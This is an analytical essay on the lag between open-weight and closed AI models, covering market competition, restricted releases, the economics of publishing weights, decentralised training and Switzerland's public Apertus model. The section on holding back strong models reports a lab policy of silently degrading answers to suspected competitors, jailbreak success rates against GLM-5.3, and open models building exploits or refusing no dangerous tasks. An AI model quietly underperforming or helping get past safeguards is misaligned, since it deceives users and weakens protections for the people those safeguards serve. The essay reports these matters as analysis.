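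The lag then grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore 93 days behind on December 3, and the "about three months" that people now quote comes from that figure.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

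The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only this field. The best open-weight model on it, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

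Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi suspected that the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and estimated that it was at least four months behind and probably six.

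Unreleased models make the true lag longer than any of these figures. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected users, so it would not count in Raschka's comparison. Outsiders cannot measure how much such models add to the lag.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If AI research speeds up, a lab gets further ahead in three months than it used to. A three-month lag might matter little to a company that wants help with its accounts, but a great deal to one whose rival is using AI to design better AI.

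### Furman's case and Smith's reply

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, argued in the *New York Times* in February 2026 that people who fear an AI monopoly have misread the industry. He wrote that the leading edge of AI had "become fiercely competitive" instead of consolidating, which had brought fast innovation, lower costs and more choice (quoted in RealClearMarkets' *It's Good That Competition In the AI Space Is Brutal*). His main reasons, as summarized in the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*, are that customers can switch easily, open models are available, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete intensely. He accepted that profits were uncertain and that AI might still need regulation to manage its risks.

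That September, in Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), Furman argued that chatbots lack the network effects that made Facebook dominant and that moving from ChatGPT to Claude has so far been fairly easy. AI companies have the valuations and spending plans of businesses that expect to win most of the market, but he thinks it far from certain that any will.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, gave reasons to expect the opposite in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, published on Noahpinion in April 2026. He began with coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision and had brought in a great deal of money, mostly from businesses. Smith thought Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue or soon would. Those two companies seemed to dominate the market, while Meta and xAI appeared unable to keep up.

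Smith then argued that security spending could entrench the two leaders. If attackers use a very capable model to break into a bank, the bank needs one at least as good to defend itself, so both sides keep paying for the newest model. Even if the labs keep their best models away from criminals, defenders still have to buy those models to look for flaws. Smith expected the same pressure in other contests, such as financial trading, lawsuits and fraud prevention. He allowed that trailing labs might catch up if progress slowed.

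The two economists disagree less than they seem to. Furman also told the Harvard Gazette that in cybersecurity and military espionage "the second best just may not work". The main question is how much of the economy depends on having a better model than a rival. A model that translates a manual well enough is just as useful when someone else has a better one, but a model that defends a network is less useful when an attacker has a better one. If most uses are like translation, many suppliers can survive. If a large share of spending goes to uses like network defense, buyers will pay far more for a slightly better model, and most of that money will go to the few labs that can provide one.

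Evidence since April supports parts of both arguments. The same two companies still led on ability in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra level at the top of Epoch AI's index, although Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Smith was too quick to dismiss Meta, which now has a model ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's main index. Customers also saw discounts of up to 75% in the summer, which two secure leaders would have had little reason to offer.

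The business survey that Bloomberg Opinion cited suggests that use below the frontier has shifted towards open-weight models. *Technically* reports that Chinese open-weight models have gone from a negligible share to a majority of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to shop around, so its figures probably overstate the shift in the wider market.

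Open-weight models can also have a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue. In a hypothetical case where they handled 60% of all tokens at a fifth of the price of closed models, they would earn only about 23% of the revenue. Open-weight suppliers could therefore win most of the routine work while two or three closed labs kept most of the revenue, which they could use to pay for the next training run.

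### Will AI become a cheap utility?

Some people expect AI to become a utility, as cheap and unremarkable as electricity, so that even the leaders' advantage stops mattering. Furman compares frontier labs to engineers who raise a car's top speed from 300 miles an hour to 500. Racing drivers care about the difference, but everyone else could manage with a car that does 100. Competition to build the best model might then serve fewer and fewer customers. Smith also wondered in December 2025 whether AI would turn out like solar power or airlines, which are very important but earn thin profits.

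Falling prices give this argument some support. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

The price of a given level of performance is falling, but the best models are not necessarily getting cheaper, so customers who always move to the newest one may see no saving. Even the strongest open models are not especially cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The models cheap enough to serve as a utility are mostly smaller or older ones.

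If competition pushes prices down to the cost of running a model, suppliers cannot recover what they spent on training it. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert thinks the long-run prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability, because investment follows revenue. He expects open models to do well in repetitive automated tasks, while closed labs may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. Furman warns that financial markets will suffer if AI companies cannot stop rivals from driving prices down. Wheeler expects such a bust to leave fewer companies, so very low prices could eventually lead to concentration.

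The comparison with electricity also undermines the conclusion people usually draw from it. Nearly every household in a rich country can afford power, but it often comes through a single local network, which governments regulate or own because customers have no alternative. Low prices give people access to a utility but don't settle who sets the terms. If AI becomes a cheap utility, we should therefore expect more argument about public control.

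### Holding back the strongest models

Competition does little for people who want a model that its developer won't sell them. The main example is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published with Anthropic, describes Mythos as the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability before long, so it first gave Mythos only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

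Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, which would last only until open-weight models caught up. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and benefits from this comparison. But Epoch AI, which sells neither model, also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but users had not yet received.

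Closed models had a real but short head start over open-weight models when critics first doubted that holding Mythos back would achieve much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model then available, and judged it "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) overstated the case when it argued in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap.

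Others doubted that the danger justified the restriction. Lambert wrote in early October that if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people nicknamed Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the original view but admits to being nervous about it and thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal must still get people to visit a malicious website.

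The arguments for and against the delay both depend on repairs. A list of 10,000 flaws protects nobody until programmers fix them and users install the updates. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that attackers can exploit a flaw after it is fixed but before users install the update, so a few months' warning helps most where updates reach users quickly.

A restricted release also concentrates access. Anthropic decided who counted as a trusted defender, and everyone else had to use weaker tools. By June the government was also involved. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. Outside oversight may make such decisions more legitimate, but it does not let more people use the model.

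Anthropic announced the Mythos restriction, but under the policy it later reversed, a product could silently give worse answers to a user who seemed to be training a competing system. A lab has a commercial reason to want such a policy, because competitors can use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, to acquire some of its ability cheaply. Zvi believes Moonshot did this with Claude to help make Kimi K3, though it explains only part of the model's quality. Safety is another possible reason, since a distilled copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Keeping the policy secret also makes it harder to evade, because a user who sees a refusal can disguise the next request.

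Honest users cannot tell when a model's hidden limits are affecting them. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security firm Hacktron complain about this in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. When a model openly refuses security work, they know to use something else, but when it quietly gets worse, they can't tell why, and an older version may do better. This is a serious problem for security testers because when a model finds no flaws, they can't tell whether the software is sound or the model has been weakened.

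Hacktron therefore tested whether open-weight models could replace closed ones in its work. It asked eight models to find 15 vulnerabilities that programmers had fixed only after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen the fixes. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, but not by much. A usable alternative, even a slightly worse one, gives customers some protection against a developer's secret restrictions.

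### Why companies publish weights, and when they stop

Giving away a model that cost millions or billions of dollars to train can make commercial sense. Alibaba publishes versions of its Qwen model and charges businesses to run them on its cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out mathematically when a developer gains from this kind of openness and when from holding back.

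Their economic model has two periods and three companies. In the first period, an established developer sells an AI model to a business customer, which adapts it for its own users, as the maker of a coding tool might. The developer sets a high or low fee and decides how open to be with weights, documentation, software tools and licence terms. In the second period, a rival developer arrives and the customer chooses between the two.

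More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the customer adapts it more, uses it more and pays more in fees. But the published information also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later. What holds the customer back is experience: its staff learn the strengths and failings of the model they already use, and in the basic version of the theory that knowledge is useless with another. Let *Q* be the customer's use of the model in the first period, *k* the strength of this learning and *η* the degree of openness. If both developers charge the same low fee in the second period, the customer stays when

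*kQ* ≥ *η*.

To keep the customer, what the customer has learned must be worth at least as much as the help that openness gives the rival. The developer can choose among three strategies. In "Harvest" it opens up completely, charges the high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. In "Defend" it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. In "Dominate" it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use and learning that the developer can be fairly open and still keep the customer.

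The table shows the developer's total profit from each strategy, calculated by applying the formulas to the values in one of the paper's illustrations. The customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and full openness is 1.5.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
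| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 1.29 |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer costs too much, so the developer gives everything away and earns what it can. As learning gets stronger, the customer becomes worth keeping, and openness falls by more than three-quarters. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts its fee and becomes more open again. Openness is therefore a poor guide to a company's intentions. A developer may be open because it has given up on keeping its customers, or because it is confident that they won't leave.

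A law that required full openness could backfire in this model. With *k* at 0.25, the developer could no longer keep its customer, so it would switch to Harvest and raise its fee. The customer's use would fall by about two-fifths in the first period but rise somewhat in the second. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when the early loss to society outweighs the later gain. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience to another AI model.

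The theory assumes that the competing models are about equally capable, so it fits a close race among followers better than a lab with a clear lead. It also leaves out safety, national policy and the wish to hurt a competitor, all of which may affect a real decision to release weights. But companies do change their approach to releasing weights, as the theory allows. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing them. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction, releasing open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its best models closed.

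Open weights spread a good deal of power. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen, according to a count by the model library Hugging Face that Xu and colleagues cite. A business with its own copy doesn't have to worry that the developer will weaken the model, raise the price or cut off access. But because the developer no longer controls these copies, it also can't stop anyone from misusing them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology.

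The ability to build the next model spreads much less. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't get the chips, staff or money that went into it. Its maker, Moonshot, reportedly told investors after Kimi K3's success that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. Shareholders may be less patient with the company giving away its best product. Chinese developers also have less computing power than American ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

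If every company stopped publishing weights tomorrow, people could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro as long as they had machines to run it. But if closed models kept improving, it would be about 15 months behind them a year later. People who want an open model near the frontier depend on someone continuing to train and release new ones.

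## Volunteers training a model together

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba give models away, but they train them in large data centres, as closed labs do. Volunteers who pooled their own computers for decentralised training wouldn't need a data centre, and they could keep building new models even if every company stopped publishing weights.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops software for this purpose, held a public trial in 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of educational web text over 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, 55% of which had one of two gaming graphics cards, the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090.

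Few of the machines were ordinary home computers, though. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, while a good gaming PC might have 64. Of all the machines, 22% had a graphics card designed for data centres. Many contributors were probably using servers that they rented or had access to at work.

Covenant-72B is a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with at least 70 participants over the course of the run (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). They used Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people in cryptocurrency for contributing computing power, so the participants were closer to paid suppliers than to volunteers. The run began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar Research's *checkpoint one*, and the team presented the finished model in March 2026.

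### Why home internet is too slow

The simplest way to share out training is to give every machine a full copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each machine computes a gradient, a list of how every weight should change to reduce the errors on its batch. The machines exchange their gradients, average them and all apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Then they start on the next batch.

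A gradient has one number for every weight, so each exchange means sending about as much data as the whole model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes about 235,000 exchanges. Over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

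Data centre links carry hundreds of gigabits a second, with delays of a few millionths of a second. Home connections carry perhaps a thousandth as much, with delays of hundredths to tenths of a second. Home machines also join and leave during training, and ordinary training software stops when one machine disappears. In the Pluralis run, contributors' machines left 607 times.

### Sending less, and less often

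In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which lets machines exchange updates much less often:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy alone for many steps, using its own text.
3. It then compares its new weights with the old ones to find the total change.
4. The machines exchange these totals, average them and apply the average to the copy they started from.
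5. They all begin the next round with the result.

If machines exchange data every 500 steps instead of after every step, each sends one five-hundredth as much. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers found this reduced performance only slightly.

Machines can also compress each update. Covenant-72B's participants divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. They rounded each of these to 2 bits and added 12 bits to mark its position. This reduced each block from the usual 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each machine kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next update, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

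Covenant's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. This and the compression cut their traffic by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending full gradients at every step. Lidin and colleagues report that a typical round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time.

Participants probably needed faster connections for this than the paper assumes, which are 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Based on the paper's compression figures, one update for a 72-billion-parameter model is almost 16 gigabits. Uploading that at 110 megabits a second takes well over two minutes, and each participant also had to download everyone else's updates.

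### Splitting the model

DiLoCo normally requires each participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting eight costs about $50 an hour, and concludes that almost nobody could join, even though the rules let anyone in. Cruz is promoting a rival system, but the low participation supports the criticism. On average, only 17 participants were contributing at any one time.

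Pluralis divided its model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. Text went through the stages in order, and corrections went through them in reverse. Contributors worked on the five middle stages, each of which held 4 of the model's 32 layers, so a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough.

The drawback is that machines have to pass on intermediate results for every passage. Pluralis-8B represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of data at every boundary between stages. Sending that takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits a second, the slowest connection Pluralis accepted, while the calculations for one stage take about 0.3 seconds.

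Pluralis therefore designed the model so that the receiving machine can reconstruct all 5,120 numbers exactly from about 51 numbers and a fixed part that both machines already know. The sender transmits only the 51, which reduces the traffic a hundredfold. The drawback is that this design limits how much of the model training can adjust. Pluralis-8B has the structure of a 12-billion-parameter model, but only 8.6 billion adjustable numbers.

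Several machines held copies of each stage, and the copies had to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, while training continued. This covered every weight once every 400 steps.

Slow connections matter less as models grow. If engineers double how many numbers represent each token, the traffic between stages doubles but the calculation within each stage quadruples, so machines spend less of their time waiting. Epoch AI expects that bandwidth won't limit the size of decentralised runs any time soon, although nobody has tested all the techniques together at a large scale.

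### The cost in efficiency and quality

The Pluralis network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a comparable run on H100s in a data centre. Contributors' graphics cards were busy a little under half the time, while the machines Pluralis ran itself at either end of the model were busy more than 80%. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference. Machines with the longest delays did about 40% less work than those with the shortest, partly because they tended to have weaker cards.

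DiLoCo has a different drawback, which grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one participant to eight worsened the model as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 would need six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that decentralised training can produce a respectable model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 scored higher, 84.3% to 80.6%, on a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. Earlier decentralised models had done much worse on MMLU. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Nous Research's Consilience scored 24.2%, about what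 guessing would achieve.

However, Llama 2 came out in 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a bit old-fashioned now.

The quality of Pluralis-8B is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues compared its errors on the training text with those of a reference model trained on a single reliable cluster. The reference model, which used the same compression and stopped training after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, did slightly better. The comparison suggests that unreliable machines did little harm, but it does not show how much the compression reduced quality.

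### How far behind the frontier

A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. This gives:

- Pluralis-8B: 6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP
- Covenant-72B: 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

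Pluralis measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP for its own run, about a fifth more than the formula gives. The extra compute probably includes calculations that machines repeated because they had not stored the results. The difference is small compared with the gap between this run and Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
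|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 |
| Grok 4 | not public | not public | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of a training run's scale. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and Cruz presents it as the largest training run ever conducted over the open internet. But it had used only about a fortieth of the compute that went into Pluralis-8B when the team stopped it after about two days to save money. It ran on 48 rented chips in five American data centres.

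At the pace of the Pluralis run, matching Grok 4's training compute would take about 2,100 years. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and labs have probably trained larger models since. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier training run at the end of 2026 takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B took.

Some advocates describe these projects as if they already competed with the leaders. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) claims that independent contributors are training "frontier-scale models" and closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. The Pluralis run had 330 contributed machines in total, and about 60 at a time, but the article says it used thousands of graphics processors.

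### Can the networks catch up?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the frontier. Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. The time *n* needed to close it is then given by

4ⁿ = 1,000, so *n* = log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5.0 years.

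That would be the end of 2030. Epoch AI itself estimates five and a half years, or the middle of 2031, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. It probably used less rounded figures.

Twentyfold growth is easier to sustain from a tiny base, so Epoch AI also looked at how large such networks might become. The biggest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A network of that size could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is about 40 times the compute of Covenant-72B and similar to that of GPT-4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could do that many in a month. At that rate, the site would take about a day and a half to match the volunteer network's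 100 days of work.

Bitcoin is a more generous comparison. Epoch AI values the machines that maintain its network at about $30 billion. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin's machines earn money for their owners, many of which are large companies. A decentralised training network would have to pay people to reach that size, and it might then rely little on volunteers.

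From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 scale, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. That duration looks too optimistic, because at twentyfold a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. By then the frontier would have grown almost a hundredfold and would still be about 20 times ahead. This strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralised training won't reach the frontier this decade.

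So far, 2026 has fallen short of the trend. Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs of December 2025 between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Twentyfold growth from the top of that range would produce a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, apparently still the largest decentralised run with published results, used about 4% of that. It was already under way when Epoch AI made its forecast.

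Later projects have been smaller. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the part of Bittensor that had trained Covenant-72B. The same part later produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, which has 10 billion parameters. Pluralis's network shrank too. Pluralis reports that an earlier model with 7.5 billion parameters used more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics processors, about five times as many as outsiders contributed to Pluralis-8B.

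One year is too short to prove that growth has ended, and a single large project could restore the trend. But if the gap is now a factor of 10,000, closing it at the same growth rates would take more than six and a half years, until 2033.

Networks may have better prospects if they start from a model that someone else has trained. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, using reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines took part. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers for a computer to score. Machines can do this separately, with slightly outdated copies of the model, so they need to communicate less. A network could do the same with a leading open-weight model, but it would then depend on the company that trained the original.

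### Who runs the network

Outsiders contributed much of the computing power for Pluralis-8B, but Pluralis controlled the run. It used an admission service to decide which machines could join, check that they had the right software and assign each one to a stage. Machines also needed short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by not renewing theirs. It capped the number of outside machines at 60. Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted machines from 208 of them.

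The company also supplied a large part of the computing power. Only its machines worked on the first 5,000 steps, and it alone ran the first and last stages throughout. Those two stages had 30% of the network's rated computing power. Pluralis also ran four machines in each of the five middle stages. If these had the same graphics cards as its other machines, the company provided more than half of the total.

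Much of this control had technical reasons. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages that kept copies of each stage similar, because a contributor who left at the wrong moment would have spoiled the result for everyone. In tests on a smaller model, learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of machines completed each round of averaging. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and say their goal is a system without a central organiser. Until someone builds one, contributors have to trust whoever runs the admission service.

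Pluralis also wants contributors to own what they train. A network can't easily earn money from a model that anyone can copy, since customers could run it themselves. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the weights inside the network, charging for access and sharing the revenue among participants. This would give contributors the part-ownership that advocates of decentralised training had already suggested as payment.

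Splitting the model isn't enough to keep it secret, because someone could join repeatedly under different names and collect every stage. The proposed defence is to keep changing the stages so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its results by a matrix *V*, and the next begins by multiplying them by a matrix *U*. The network picks a random matrix *T* that has an inverse, and replaces *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*. The model works as before, because

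(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *VU*.

But an old copy of the first stage no longer works with a new copy of the second. Long and colleagues tested this on models with roughly half a billion and one billion parameters. Making the copies incompatible added 1.6% to training time, and repairing a model assembled from mismatched stages took at least 60% as many tokens as training one from scratch.

The defence assumes that nobody controls more than a small fraction of the machines. Pluralis had machines in every stage of Pluralis-8B and saved regular copies of the weights, so Pluralis, unlike the contributors, could have assembled the whole model at any time.

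Outsiders could use a model like this only through the network and at the network's price, so to them it would be as closed as Claude or GPT. Contributors might receive an income, but a share of revenue doesn't give them a vote on what data to use, whom to serve or when to stop training. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI likewise gives it no right to appoint directors.

Bittensor shows that disputes can arise even in a network presented as having no one in charge. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the network in April 2026, a month after presenting the model. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people managed upgrades to the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled all three and had punished Covenant by suspending its payments. Bittensor's cryptocurrency fell 15% within two hours. In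 The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments and had not forced Covenant out.

Covenant AI had already published its model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so it could leave the network and keep the model. Contributors to an unextractable model would have no copy to take with them, so the secrecy that makes their share worth owning would also make it much harder to leave managers they no longer trust.

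## Public and multinational models: Apertus and EUROPA

Contributors to a volunteer network have to trust whoever runs it, whereas a public institution answers to voters, at least indirectly. It may also already have a publicly funded supercomputer. Switzerland used one to build a language model in 2025. In June 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), chose a consortium to build a much larger model on the EU's shared supercomputers.

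### Switzerland's Apertus

Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. The model comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 graphics processors.

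Training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is 13 times the compute used to train the decentralised model Covenant-72B, and about an eightieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the Apertus training run would need about 500 years of H100 chip time. That would cost $8 million at OpenAI's rate of roughly $16,000 per chip per year, or $16 million at half that efficiency. Salaries, trial runs and the supercomputer itself would add to the cost.

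Apertus is fully open-source. Anyone can download its weights, training code, intermediate versions and the scripts that rebuild its training data, and the licence permits commercial use. Hernández-Cano and colleagues were also unusually careful about the data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors to stay away. The team excluded sites that had opted out this way by January 2025, even from data collected before the sites objected.

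Apertus's developers also tried to stop the model from reproducing its training text. Their training method, the Goldfish objective, leaves some tokens of each passage out of the error calculation, so the model never learns the whole passage. This suppressed word-for-word recall even of text that appeared 128 times in training.

About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English. The data cover 1,811 languages, including Romansh, which is one of Switzerland's four national languages but has few speakers.

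In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which is better at reasoning and can also handle images. CSCS (2026) describes several uses of Apertus. The canton of Ticino runs it on its own systems to translate sensitive government documents, and a news site in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. EPFL researchers have used it as one of the bases for an open medical model.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads by September. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived models. The 70 deployments are more informative than the downloads, which are a poor measure of use because one organisation can download the same files many times.

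### Is "a year or two behind" good enough?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want other countries to copy Switzerland. In their essay *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security, March 2026), they say Apertus is "roughly a year or two behind" the big companies' models but "more than adequate for the vast majority of applications".

Apertus has lagged the best American models by more than a year. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the lag, told Ibrahim that the first version was already about two years behind at launch. The Swiss team did not update the model until July 2026, so by the same measure it was two and a half years behind when the essay appeared.

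The Zurich software agency Liip has compared Apertus with OpenAI's cheaper models on a chatbot that answers questions about the city. The chatbot first retrieves official documents and then has the model write an answer from them. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) gives these results for questions from real users:

| Automatic score | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
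|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 91.5% | 87.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Good answers | 40.2% | 59.2% | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Faithfulness to the documents (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024 as a small, cheap model. Two years later, Apertus 1.5 still gave fewer good answers than that.

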